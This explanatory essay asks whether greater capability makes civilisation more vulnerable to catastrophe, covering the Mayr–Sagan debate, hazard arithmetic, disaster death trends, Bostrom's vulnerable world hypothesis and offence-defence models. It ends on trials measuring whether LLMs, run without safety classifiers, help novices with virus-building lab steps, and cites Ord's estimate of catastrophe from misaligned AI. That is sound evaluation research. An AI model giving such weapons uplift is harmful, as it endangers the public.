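# Whether Greater Cognitive Capability Makes a Civilisation More Vulnerable to Catastrophe

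## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Biologists, philosophers of risk and economists have each asked whether greater cognitive capability makes a civilisation more vulnerable to catastrophe. The question arises because human cognitive abilities have both protected people and created new dangers. Planning, language and toolmaking helped people survive ice ages, and sanitation and medicine, including vaccines, later helped them survive epidemics. The same abilities, applied to physics and engineering, produced nuclear weapons, which could kill billions of people.

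That record alone does not settle whether capability makes a society safer. The answer depends on how much danger each new ability removes, how much it adds, and the period considered. Popular writing often ignores these factors and treats intelligence itself as what saves or destroys a society. Writers attribute one well-known pessimistic claim, that intelligence is a "lethal mutation", to a biologist who did not say this in the debate they cite.

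### The exchange between Mayr and Sagan

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) in the newsletter *Bioastronomy News*. SETI astronomers use radio telescopes to listen for signals from other civilisations. In his opening essay, *Can SETI Succeed?*, Mayr argued that success required eight conditions, six of them improbable. The relevant one here is the evolution of high intelligence. He pointed out that eyes evolved independently scores of times, but high intelligence evolved only once among what he guessed might be 50 billion species. He could think of only two reasons for this. Either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or it is extraordinarily difficult for a lineage to acquire, since brains use a great deal of energy and the human brain seems to have needed a rare combination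 of favourable circumstances.

*A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* came to centre on Sagan's remark that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr answered that life on Earth refutes this, because if being smart were better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart, and they never did. Sagan replied that bacteria are among the ancestors of humans, so some of their descendants did become smart. He added that Mayr could not base his own case on the only planet anyone has studied and then forbid others to extrapolate from it.

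Mayr's evidence concerns how often intelligence arises, not how long intelligent species last. A trait may be rare because few lineages can evolve it, yet still protect every species that has it. Later biological research has not settled even the first question. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a review of genetic and fossil evidence, proposes an explanation similar to Mayr's first, that selection normally fails to retain human-type intelligence because it harms the animals that have it under most conditions. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* reports that published estimates of the share of life-bearing planets that develop complex life and intelligence range from very low to very high, with about 1% in between.

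Mayr said little about survival itself. He wrote that civilisations are inevitably short-lived and counted at least 20 in the past 10,000 years, only one of which learned to send and receive radio signals, but he did not say why they ended. Sagan explained only one case, noting that Western Europeans destroyed the Aztecs and that the civilisation that built radio telescopes was also at the forefront of weapons technology. This is the closest the exchange comes to the idea that capability is dangerous, though the danger is to a rival civilisation.

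Neither the phrase "lethal mutation" nor nuclear war comes up in the debate. The phrase seems to come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Human intelligence and the environment*, Chomsky (2010) told an audience that Mayr "basically argued" that intelligence is a kind of lethal mutation. A later essay, *Prospects for Survival*, makes it easier to distinguish Mayr's view from Chomsky's comment. Chomsky first reports Mayr's rejection of the claim that it is better to be smart, and then adds: "In other words, what we call intelligence may be a lethal mutation." He also repeats Mayr's figure of 100,000 years for the average life of a species, hinting that humans have outlived their term. In his own essay, Mayr uses that figure to estimate how many species have ever lived, and says that widespread, populous species may last for millions of years.

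The attribution has since taken on a life of its own. Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025), an essay by the environmental writer Richard Heinberg, opens with the lethal mutation as Mayr's own late conclusion and supports it only with passages from the debate. Slijepcevic, in *The Astrobiological Cat*, summarises Mayr's side as an argument that runs from bigger brains to nuclear war, plague and environmental ruin. None of that is in Mayr's contributions. (Mayr had also published a paper in 1994 called *Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?*, so the correction holds for the debate and not necessarily for everything he wrote.)

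Chomsky's thesis may still be true. He bases it on nuclear weapons and climate change, which are serious evidence, but it has to be judged on that evidence without the 50 billion species.

### Capability, robustness and vulnerability

Part of the confusion arises because Mayr used "intelligence" to mean a property of brains, while Sagan, when he spoke of radar and radio telescopes, meant technology. Technology can differ greatly between societies whose members have much the same brains. By Mayr's own count, one species founded all 20 civilisations, but only one of the 20 built a radio. *Capability* here means what a society or system can understand and bring about, whether through individual intelligence, shared knowledge or technology. Over recorded history, individual intelligence has probably changed little, while shared knowledge and technology have grown enormously. This is one reason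 the evolutionary record of brains is a poor guide to the risks of physics.

The definition deliberately leaves out success, so a society that can build a hydrogen bomb has that capability even if the bomb later destroys it. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* rejects the hypothesis that intelligent species destroy themselves, because it defines intelligence as adaptive and holds that a fatally maladaptive set of skills should be called something else. Intelligence can be defined that way, but doing so settles the question before anyone examines the evidence.

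*Robustness* is the ability to keep functioning under a particular kind of shock. For example, a country with a year's grain in store is robust to a failed harvest but just as exposed as its neighbours to a new virus.

*Vulnerability* is the existence of a route by which a plausible event or action would cause catastrophe. It doesn't measure how likely that catastrophe is. A state that completes a large nuclear arsenal has created a vulnerability, even if the chance that anyone fires the weapons is tiny. Under this definition, the question of whether capability makes a civilisation more vulnerable is too easy to answer, because one new route is enough for a yes. Most people want to know whether the overall danger has grown, which requires a measure of likelihood.

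Readers also need to know what kind of event the likelihood refers to. A *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the death of a large share of humanity, from which recovery may be possible. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A war that killed half of all people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. The fall of the Maya cities ended a civilisation in Mayr's sense, but it was neither kind of catastrophe.

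### Hazard and survival

The *hazard rate*, written h, is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. *Cumulative risk* is the probability that the catastrophe happens at any time in the period considered. A short calculation links the two. If the hazard at time t is h(t), the chance of getting through a brief interval dt is 1 − h(t)dt. To get through a long period a society must get through every brief interval in it, so the chances multiply, and in the limit the product becomes an exponential. The probability S of surviving a period of length T is

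S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

and the cumulative risk is 1 − S(T). For a catastrophe from which people could recover, "survival" means only that no such catastrophe has yet happened.

Sagan put the chance of a civilisation-destroying asteroid or comet impact in the next century at about one in 2,000. If the hazard is constant, that converts to about one in 200,000 a year.

Capability acts on different parts of the hazard in different directions, so it helps to split it:

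h(t) = h_natural(t) + h_self-made(t)

The natural part covers impacts, eruptions and diseases that no one created. The self-made part covers what people do to themselves, deliberately or by accident. If a natural famine sets off a nuclear war, one has to assign the result to one part or the other to avoid counting it twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better protection cuts a society's natural hazard from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 a year, while its self-made hazard rises from zero to 1 in 1,000 a year. Although protection from nature has improved a hundredfold, the total hazard has risen about tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001001 a year. At these rates, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years rises from about 10% to 63%.

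Natural threats now account for 0.1 per cent of this society's danger, so eliminating them all would hardly change its prospects. Cutting the self-made hazard by slightly more than 90 per cent would return the total danger to its original level. The society could also misread its own record, because anyone who looked only at deaths from famine and disease would see steady improvement throughout.

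Adding natural and self-made risks is easy, but estimating them is hard. Natural hazards have a long record, but the record of self-made hazards covers a few decades and contains no catastrophe of this size.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that capability endangers civilisation may mean any of the following:

1. Capability adds new routes to catastrophe.
2. Capability raises the yearly hazard.
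3. Capability raises cumulative risk.

Evidence for the first does not prove the other two, though it is often presented as if it did. The example shows this if the self-made hazard rises from zero to 1 in 100,000 a year instead of to 1 in 1,000.

| Invented case | Natural hazard per year | Self-made hazard per year | Total hazard per year | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
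| Before the gain in capability | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| After, with a large self-made hazard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| After, with a small self-made hazard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 91,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

In the last row, greater capability has given people a way to destroy themselves that their ancestors lacked. Yet the yearly hazard has fallen to about a ninth of its old level, and cumulative risk has fallen with it. Because the last two rows contain the same kinds of danger and differ only in how likely the self-made one is, a list of frightening inventions, however long, cannot show which row a real society is in.

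Asteroid defence is a real case of the same problem, and Sagan took both sides. He argued against Mayr that any long-lived civilisation must learn to detect and intercept the objects that threaten it. A year earlier, in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) had accepted that the risk of impact was real but judged the technology for diverting asteroids more dangerous, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can in principle push one towards it. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* reports that Sagan put the odds of needing such a system at around 1 in 10,000 in any 50-year period and thought misuse almost certainly more likely.

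A perfect asteroid defence would remove a hazard of at most about 1 in 500,000 a year, so it makes the world safer only if the yearly chance of catastrophic misuse is smaller. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis from a charity that advises donors, argues against worrying about such misuse. The possibility of using a deflected asteroid as a weapon adds a new route to catastrophe, but whether building the defence makes the world more dangerous overall depends on the chance of misuse, which nobody has measured.

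The yearly hazard and cumulative risk can also move in opposite directions, because a dangerous period may be short. For example, one society might stay as it was, with a constant natural hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year, while another gains capability, spends 200 years at the high hazard in the table's middle row, and then learns enough control to settle at the low hazard in the bottom row. During those 200 years, the second society is ten times as likely as the first to suffer a catastrophe in any given year, and its risk over the whole period is 18%, against 2% for the first. Their cumulative risks are equal after about 2,200 years. Over 10,000 years, the first society has a 63% chance of catastrophe and the second has a 27% chance.

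So capability can raise the hazard for generations and still lower the chance of catastrophe over the longer period. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue from economic models that faster technological development typically has this effect. The invented societies don't prove this, because their result depends on the assumption that the dangerous period ends. If the second society never leaves the middle row, its risk over 10,000 years is above 99.99%.

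A claim about cumulative risk therefore needs a stated period and a stated alternative. The society that stood still has the lower cumulative risk over the next century, but the other has the lower risk over the next hundred centuries. Over an endless future, both eventually fail, because any constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain. To have a chance of escaping catastrophe forever, a society must keep lowering its hazard fast enough that the integral in the survival formula stays finite.

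## What greater capability protects a society against

The case that capability makes people safer rests mainly on evidence from natural hazards, of which floods, storms, droughts and extreme temperatures are the best measured. Death counts alone can mislead, because populations have grown and more people now live on coasts and flood plains. Researchers therefore divide deaths by the number of people exposed and track that ratio over time.

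### Deaths from floods, storms and heat

Formetta and Feyen (2019), in *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards*, estimated the death rate among people exposed to 16,412 disasters between 1980 and 2016, using the reinsurer Munich Re's database. They drew a circle around the centre of each disaster, estimated from population maps how many people lived inside it, and divided the reported deaths by that number. The death rate fell about 6.5-fold between 1980–89 and 2007–16. The total number of deaths showed no significant trend, so better protection roughly cancelled out the growth in the number of people exposed.

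Disaster death rates fell as incomes rose, and fell most at the lowest incomes. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* lists earthquake-proof homes, electricity, clean water and enough money to absorb a shock among the reasons. Richer governments also pay for flood defences and early warnings. In 2007–16, the death rate in the poorer group of countries was still 4.4 times that in the richer group.

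Part of the fall could come from better record-keeping. The number of disasters in the database grew by about 17 a year, and Formetta and Feyen built their trend from median death rates. If Munich Re simply recorded more minor floods in later years, the median would drop without anyone being safer. Work by the geophysicist B. B. Cael is less prone to this problem because he studied only the deadliest events since 1988, nearly 2,000 of them, which are hard to miss in any decade. According to a University of Chicago summary, he found that floods and storms in Asia had become rarer and less deadly, which he conservatively estimates has saved about 350,000 lives. In Africa, deadly floods and storms became more frequent, apparently because populations grew in flood-prone areas.

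*Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* (Teber, Sippel and colleagues, 2026) compares regions within countries using an index of health, education and income. Across about 7,000 disasters, the median death rate fell by about 70% between 1990 and 2020. People exposed to a storm were 8.2 times as likely to die in one of the least developed regions as in one of the most developed, although the uncertainty is wide (from about 2 to 23 times). The gap persisted among floods and storms of similar intensity, so differences in weather don't explain it.

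It is less clear whether the improvement is continuing. Teber and colleagues report large gains against floods, while an earlier analysis of 913 floods found little progress after 2000. They suggest that their larger sample explains the disagreement, but their trend starts in 1990, so both results could be right if most of the gain came before 2000. Formetta and Feyen also found that the decline levelled off. Europe may be an exception. *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe* estimates that lower vulnerability since 1950 cut the impact of floods by 39–63% overall and by 61–75% in the decade to 2020.

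Heat is an exception to this pattern. Teber and colleagues found that recorded death rates from heatwaves were nine times higher in the most developed regions than in the least developed. Older populations may explain some of the difference, and poor countries record heat deaths badly. Rich countries have made progress over time. *Improvements in life expectancy mask rising trends in heat-related excess mortality* shows that the added risk of death on very hot days fell in German cities after the mid-1990s, and estimates that it would have risen if general life expectancy had not improved.

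Heat is also no longer a purely natural hazard. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* attributes 65% of heat-related deaths during summer 2026 in the European cities it covers to human-caused climate change. Some of Europe's protection against heat therefore only offsets a danger that industrial societies created.

### Famine

Famine deaths have fallen more than deaths from weather. The famine scholar Alex de Waal estimated in *Mass Starvation* (2017) that great famines killed close to a million people a year on average in the century after 1870, and roughly 75,000 a year after 1980, when the world's population was more than three times its 1870 size. Higher yields, railways, food aid and control of the infections that kill many famine victims all contributed.

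Technology alone does not prevent famine. The deadliest famine on record struck China in 1959–61, when the state had railways, granaries and a national administration. It killed at least 15 million people, and some estimates exceed 40 million. Officials seized grain based on inflated harvest reports and kept exporting it while villagers starved. The government's reach into the countryside made the seizures possible, so in this case greater capability harmed people it might have helped feed. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* (2025) indicates that politics matters for other hazards too.

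### How low the natural risk of extinction already was

Floods and famines kill people without threatening the species. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to bound the natural extinction rate. If natural causes give a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so any rate that makes humanity's actual survival time extremely improbable can be ruled out.

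*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, and at 1 in 87,000 it would be one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the probable upper limit falls to 1 in 870,000. The actual risk may be far below these limits.

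One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that asks the question will find a long history behind it, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding to their model the event of humans becoming able to study their own past. If that event happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small, because in a very dangerous world the few lineages that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a short history. Even with science set to arrive extremely slowly in the model, the ceilings rose by less than a factor of two.

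The objection holds only if early science was practically impossible. If scientific ability takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every scientist will find at least that much history, and the length of the record is no evidence of how likely extinction was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such fixed timing implausible, noting that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also checked the ceilings against evidence that depends much less on human survival, such as extinction rates among other mammals. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

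The bound also limits how much natural extinction risk greater capability can have removed. Nearly all of those 200,000 years passed before vaccines, weather forecasts or grain reserves, so the risk was already low for people with stone tools. If the risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, eliminating it entirely would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by about a tenth of a percentage point.

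Capability may have done much more against catastrophes short of extinction. The bound does not cover these, because even a plague that killed half of humanity would leave the survival record intact. It also does not cover natural dangers that modern life has made worse, such as a new disease that spreads by air travel. But anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year still has to explain how modern conditions raised that risk at least 14-fold.

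The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the three authors, later compared natural and human-made dangers in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes and about 1 in 6 from all causes. He attributed almost all of the total risk to human activity, including a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

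The natural total fits the survival record, since 1 in 870,000 a year is about 1 in 8,700 a century, although existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. The human-caused total is Ord's judgement, with no comparable record behind it, and he warns that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If 1 in 6 were a hundred times too high, human-caused risk would still be about 17 times the natural risk. If it were ten thousand times too high, natural risk would be the larger of the two, and no measurement rules that out.

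### Learning from failures that people survive

Much of the protection against common hazards came from repeated failure. When a society survives a shock, officials and engineers record what went wrong, and practice changes before the next one.

France became less vulnerable to heat after the heatwave of August 2003. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* compares how strongly deaths responded to high temperatures before and after that summer. With the later, weaker response, the heat that August would have killed about 3,900 people, roughly 74% fewer than it did. France introduced a national heat plan in 2004, but the plan probably explains only part of the change. *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe* links such plans to a 25% reduction in deaths from extreme heat across 102 locations in 14 countries.

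In *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management*, Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues (2022) studied 45 places that had suffered two floods or two droughts, on average 16 years apart, to see whether they had learned from the first. In 80% of them, people were less vulnerable the second time. After a flood in 1995, Barcelona spent about €136 million on its drainage and improved its warnings. A somewhat heavier storm in 2018 did €3.5 million of damage, compared with €33.6 million in 1995.

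This learning tends to stop at the size of the last disaster. In seven of the 45 places the later event was far more severe than the earlier one, and almost all of these suffered greater harm despite better management. When Malmö in Sweden was hit by an exceptional cloudburst in 2014, the sewers overflowed and damage reached about €66 million, 11 times that of the city's previous flood. Engineers build levees, sewers and reservoirs to a chosen limit, above which they stop working, and people tend to prepare for what they remember. (Protection can also store up larger failures by encouraging people to settle behind it.)

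A civilisation cannot learn from a catastrophe that ends it. Suppose each event of some kind has a probability f of being terminal. The expected number of survivable events before the terminal one is (1 − f)/f. If one event in a hundred is terminal, a society can expect 99 chances to learn first. If half are terminal, it can expect one, and if all are, it gets none. Other societies can learn from a city's destruction, but a worldwide catastrophe may leave no one to learn from it.

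Asteroid defence shows that people can sometimes prepare for a disaster without first suffering one. Astronomers learned of the danger by studying craters, the extinction of the dinosaurs and impacts on other planets. Their surveys have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, but fewer than half of those over 140 metres. In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened its orbit by about 32 minutes, compared with the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

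DART succeeded under unusually favourable conditions. Asteroids follow well-understood physics and do not change course to evade a defence, and the mission had a safe target to practise on. A real deflection would probably need years of warning. The danger was also small to begin with. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least five kilometres wide hits Earth once every six million years. Sagan and Ostro's worry about misuse also applies to DART's technique.

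### What falling disaster deaths leave open

Deaths are concentrated in a few extreme events, which barely affect a median. Two heatwaves, in Europe in 2003 and Russia in 2010, account for about 15% of the 815,293 deaths in Formetta and Feyen's data. The data also exclude epidemics. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 18 times as many deaths as all the weather disasters in the data caused over 37 years.

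A few decades without a civilisation-scale catastrophe are almost no evidence that the risk is low. A society with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 96% chance of getting through 37 years without one, compared with 99.96% for a society with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000.

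## How new knowledge creates destructive power

A civilisation's long survival is little evidence that it would survive weapons nobody has invented yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

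The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "black ball" for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No civilisation seems to have invented one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. European ships and weapons destroyed indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, but those societies had not invented them.

### A world with easy nuclear weapons

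In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

In this imagined history, Szilard sees the danger but cannot contain it. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, and that spreads the secret. If the US government bans nuclear physics, the physicists it dismisses will wonder why, and some will work it out. Foreign scientists will make the same discovery on their own. After the first cities explode, governments can confiscate batteries and stop making glass, but pieces of glass will still lie everywhere. In the milder of two endings, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under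 constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In the harsher one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and any society that later recovers can rediscover the method.

People avoided this history because of a fact about materials that nobody knew in advance. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

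Nielsen argues that an easy route to mass destruction could exist even though no one has stumbled on it, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while scientists who understand a subject can search directly for the dangerous ones. For the same reason, humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction but not on the risk from deliberate research.

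### What the hypothesis claims

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. A 15% death toll would be more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, though people could still recover from it.

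The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
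- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

This test requires devastation to be almost certain by default, so one plausible route to catastrophe is not enough to meet it. The claim concerns cumulative risk and sets no date. It does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since people could change how they police and govern the world.

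These qualifications make the hypothesis hard to refute. A peaceful century would not count against it, because the black ball could still be in the urn. Survival under a strong world government would not count against it either, because the hypothesis makes an exception for that case. Nielsen concludes that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense. He adds that even a technology that wiped people out would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

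He also describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear. That claim covers the same unexplored range of future technologies, so people who assume that progress is safe by default need evidence too.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. This is hard to base policy on, because he also says that the case for his remedies is strong roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, and he does not estimate that probability. Researchers can at least investigate narrower questions, such as how many people can make a particular weapon today.

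### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts possible black balls by who would cause the devastation and why.

| Label | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes": anyone can build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | "Safe first strike": the state that attacks first destroys its rival's weapons and escapes retaliation |
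| Type-2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": the climate is so sensitive that emissions heat the planet by 15–20°C |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that well-meaning people overlook | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the planet into strange matter |

The danger from easily made weapons depends on both how hard an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive in a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because a single success anywhere would be enough.

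No one needs apocalyptic motives to launch a safe first strike. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, two states that both preferred peace might still attack, each fearing the other would strike first. The warming example does not require malice either. Bostrom suggests that a private gain of less than 1% of annual income might tempt half the world's population to do something that would be devastating in combination. He bases this guess on how little most people give to global charity.

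Physicists have concluded that the chance of the strangelet disaster is negligible, but such analyses can contain mistakes. Scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

### Why wider access matters

Suppose that N people can use a dangerous technology, and that each of them independently misuses it in a given year with probability p. The chance that one person does not misuse it is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore

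P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| People with access, at p = 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of at least one misuse in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Giving ten times as many people access to a destructive technology makes the yearly risk of catastrophe about ten times higher, even though the average person with access is no more dangerous. While the total risk is small, it is roughly N × p, where N is the number of people with access and p is the average chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe that year. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause a catastrophe and cannot be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

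Even when scientists have good intentions, if many of them each decide whether a dangerous discovery is safe to publish, only one has to misjudge the danger for the discovery to be released. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. The article's writer argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment.

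The formula depends heavily on the assumption that people act independently with the same p. Nobody knows p, and whatever makes it high or low affects everyone at once. If a weapon is equally likely to be impossible to build or to have a misuse probability of two in a million per person, the average p is still one in a million. But with a million people, the chance of at least one misuse is 43%, rather than the 63% the formula gives, because there is a 50% chance that nobody can build the weapon.

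People also differ in how likely they are to use a weapon, and those who seek one out are more likely to use it than the average person. One person with a 50% chance of using it adds as much to the expected number of attacks as 500,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance. Vetting the few people who have early access can therefore reduce risk considerably.

Attacks can also encourage further attacks. With a million independent people, the formula implies an average of one misuse a year, and a hundred in the same year would be practically impossible. But Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack in the easy-weapons world would make the idea familiar and so prompt others. If it takes hundreds of attacks to devastate civilisation, copying could matter more than the chance of the first one. (The first attack might also provoke a crackdown that prevents others.)

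Halving the number of people with destructive motives would nearly halve the chance of a single rare attack, but Bostrom estimates that it would cut the overall risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%. The estimate is low because nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and the possible numbers span several orders of magnitude. If the range is 10,000-fold, a halving covers only about 7.5% of it on a logarithmic scale.

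### When defence can catch up

The urn also contains defensive inventions. Nielsen points out that a technology's danger depends on what else exists. Fire, for instance, is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, fire engines and building laws. Whether a new virus causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it.

Bostrom accepts that a protective technology can end a period of vulnerability, but he argues that defences may come too late or, for some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones, never. He recommends developing defences before the weapons they counter. His simple urn model does not allow for this strategy because nobody can see a ball's colour before drawing it, so he suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour.

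Even when a defence exists, more money for both sides can help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why with a model of software flaws. A program contains V unknown flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and a defender finds and repairs D at random. A flaw that both find is useless to the attacker, so the expected number of usable flaws is

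E = A × (V − D) / V

for values of A and D up to V. Suppose there are ten flaws and the two sides make equal efforts. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the figure rises to 2.5, but at eight it falls to 1.6, and at ten to zero. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort helps the attacker. Later the defender has repaired nearly everything.

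Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. Small armies leave gaps in a border that an attacker can break through, but a large enough defending army can hold the whole line. For defence to win in the long run, it is sufficient that:

1. the defender can afford to cover every route of attack;
2. full cover on a route stops the attack there;
3. an attacker who fails on every route fails overall.

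Missile defence probably does not meet the first condition, because interceptors can miss and would get in one another's way if packed densely. If a defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each has a 90% chance of hitting, then on average one missile in ten gets through. If both sides spend a hundred times as much, so that the attacker fires a thousand missiles instead of ten, an average of a hundred get through instead of one.

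Automated tools for finding software flaws could eventually help defenders, but the model excludes new flaws written in the meantime. In practice, defenders would have to find most flaws faster than programmers create them. Defenders benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, because fewer flaws are then known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore regard the short-term effect of automation as ambiguous.

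They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that the type of defence matters a great deal. A vaccine for one disease generally doesn't protect against others, while better air filtration could slow the spread of many airborne diseases, including unknown ones. But an infection that gets through can spread, so biological defences would probably have to come much closer to complete coverage than software defences.

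A greater advantage for attackers is not always worse for states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and wars are large. A bigger advantage makes war likely but tends to make it shorter and less damaging. This result applies to states that weigh the consequences of war, so it is no reason to worry less about people whom no punishment deters.

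### Whether AI is spreading dangerous skill

Artificial intelligence could increase both the number of people able to make a weapon and their chance of success. Concern about this grew in early 2025, when large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots, began to outperform biologists on written tests. One model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But answering questions correctly is different from doing the laboratory work.

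Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether LLMs help novices do the laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, and randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet alone and half to use LLMs as well. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked without instructors on five tasks modelling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

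Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Forecasters had expected a large benefit. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted that 27% would succeed with LLMs and 12% without.

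LLMs may still have helped participants in the trial. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. LLM users got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35.

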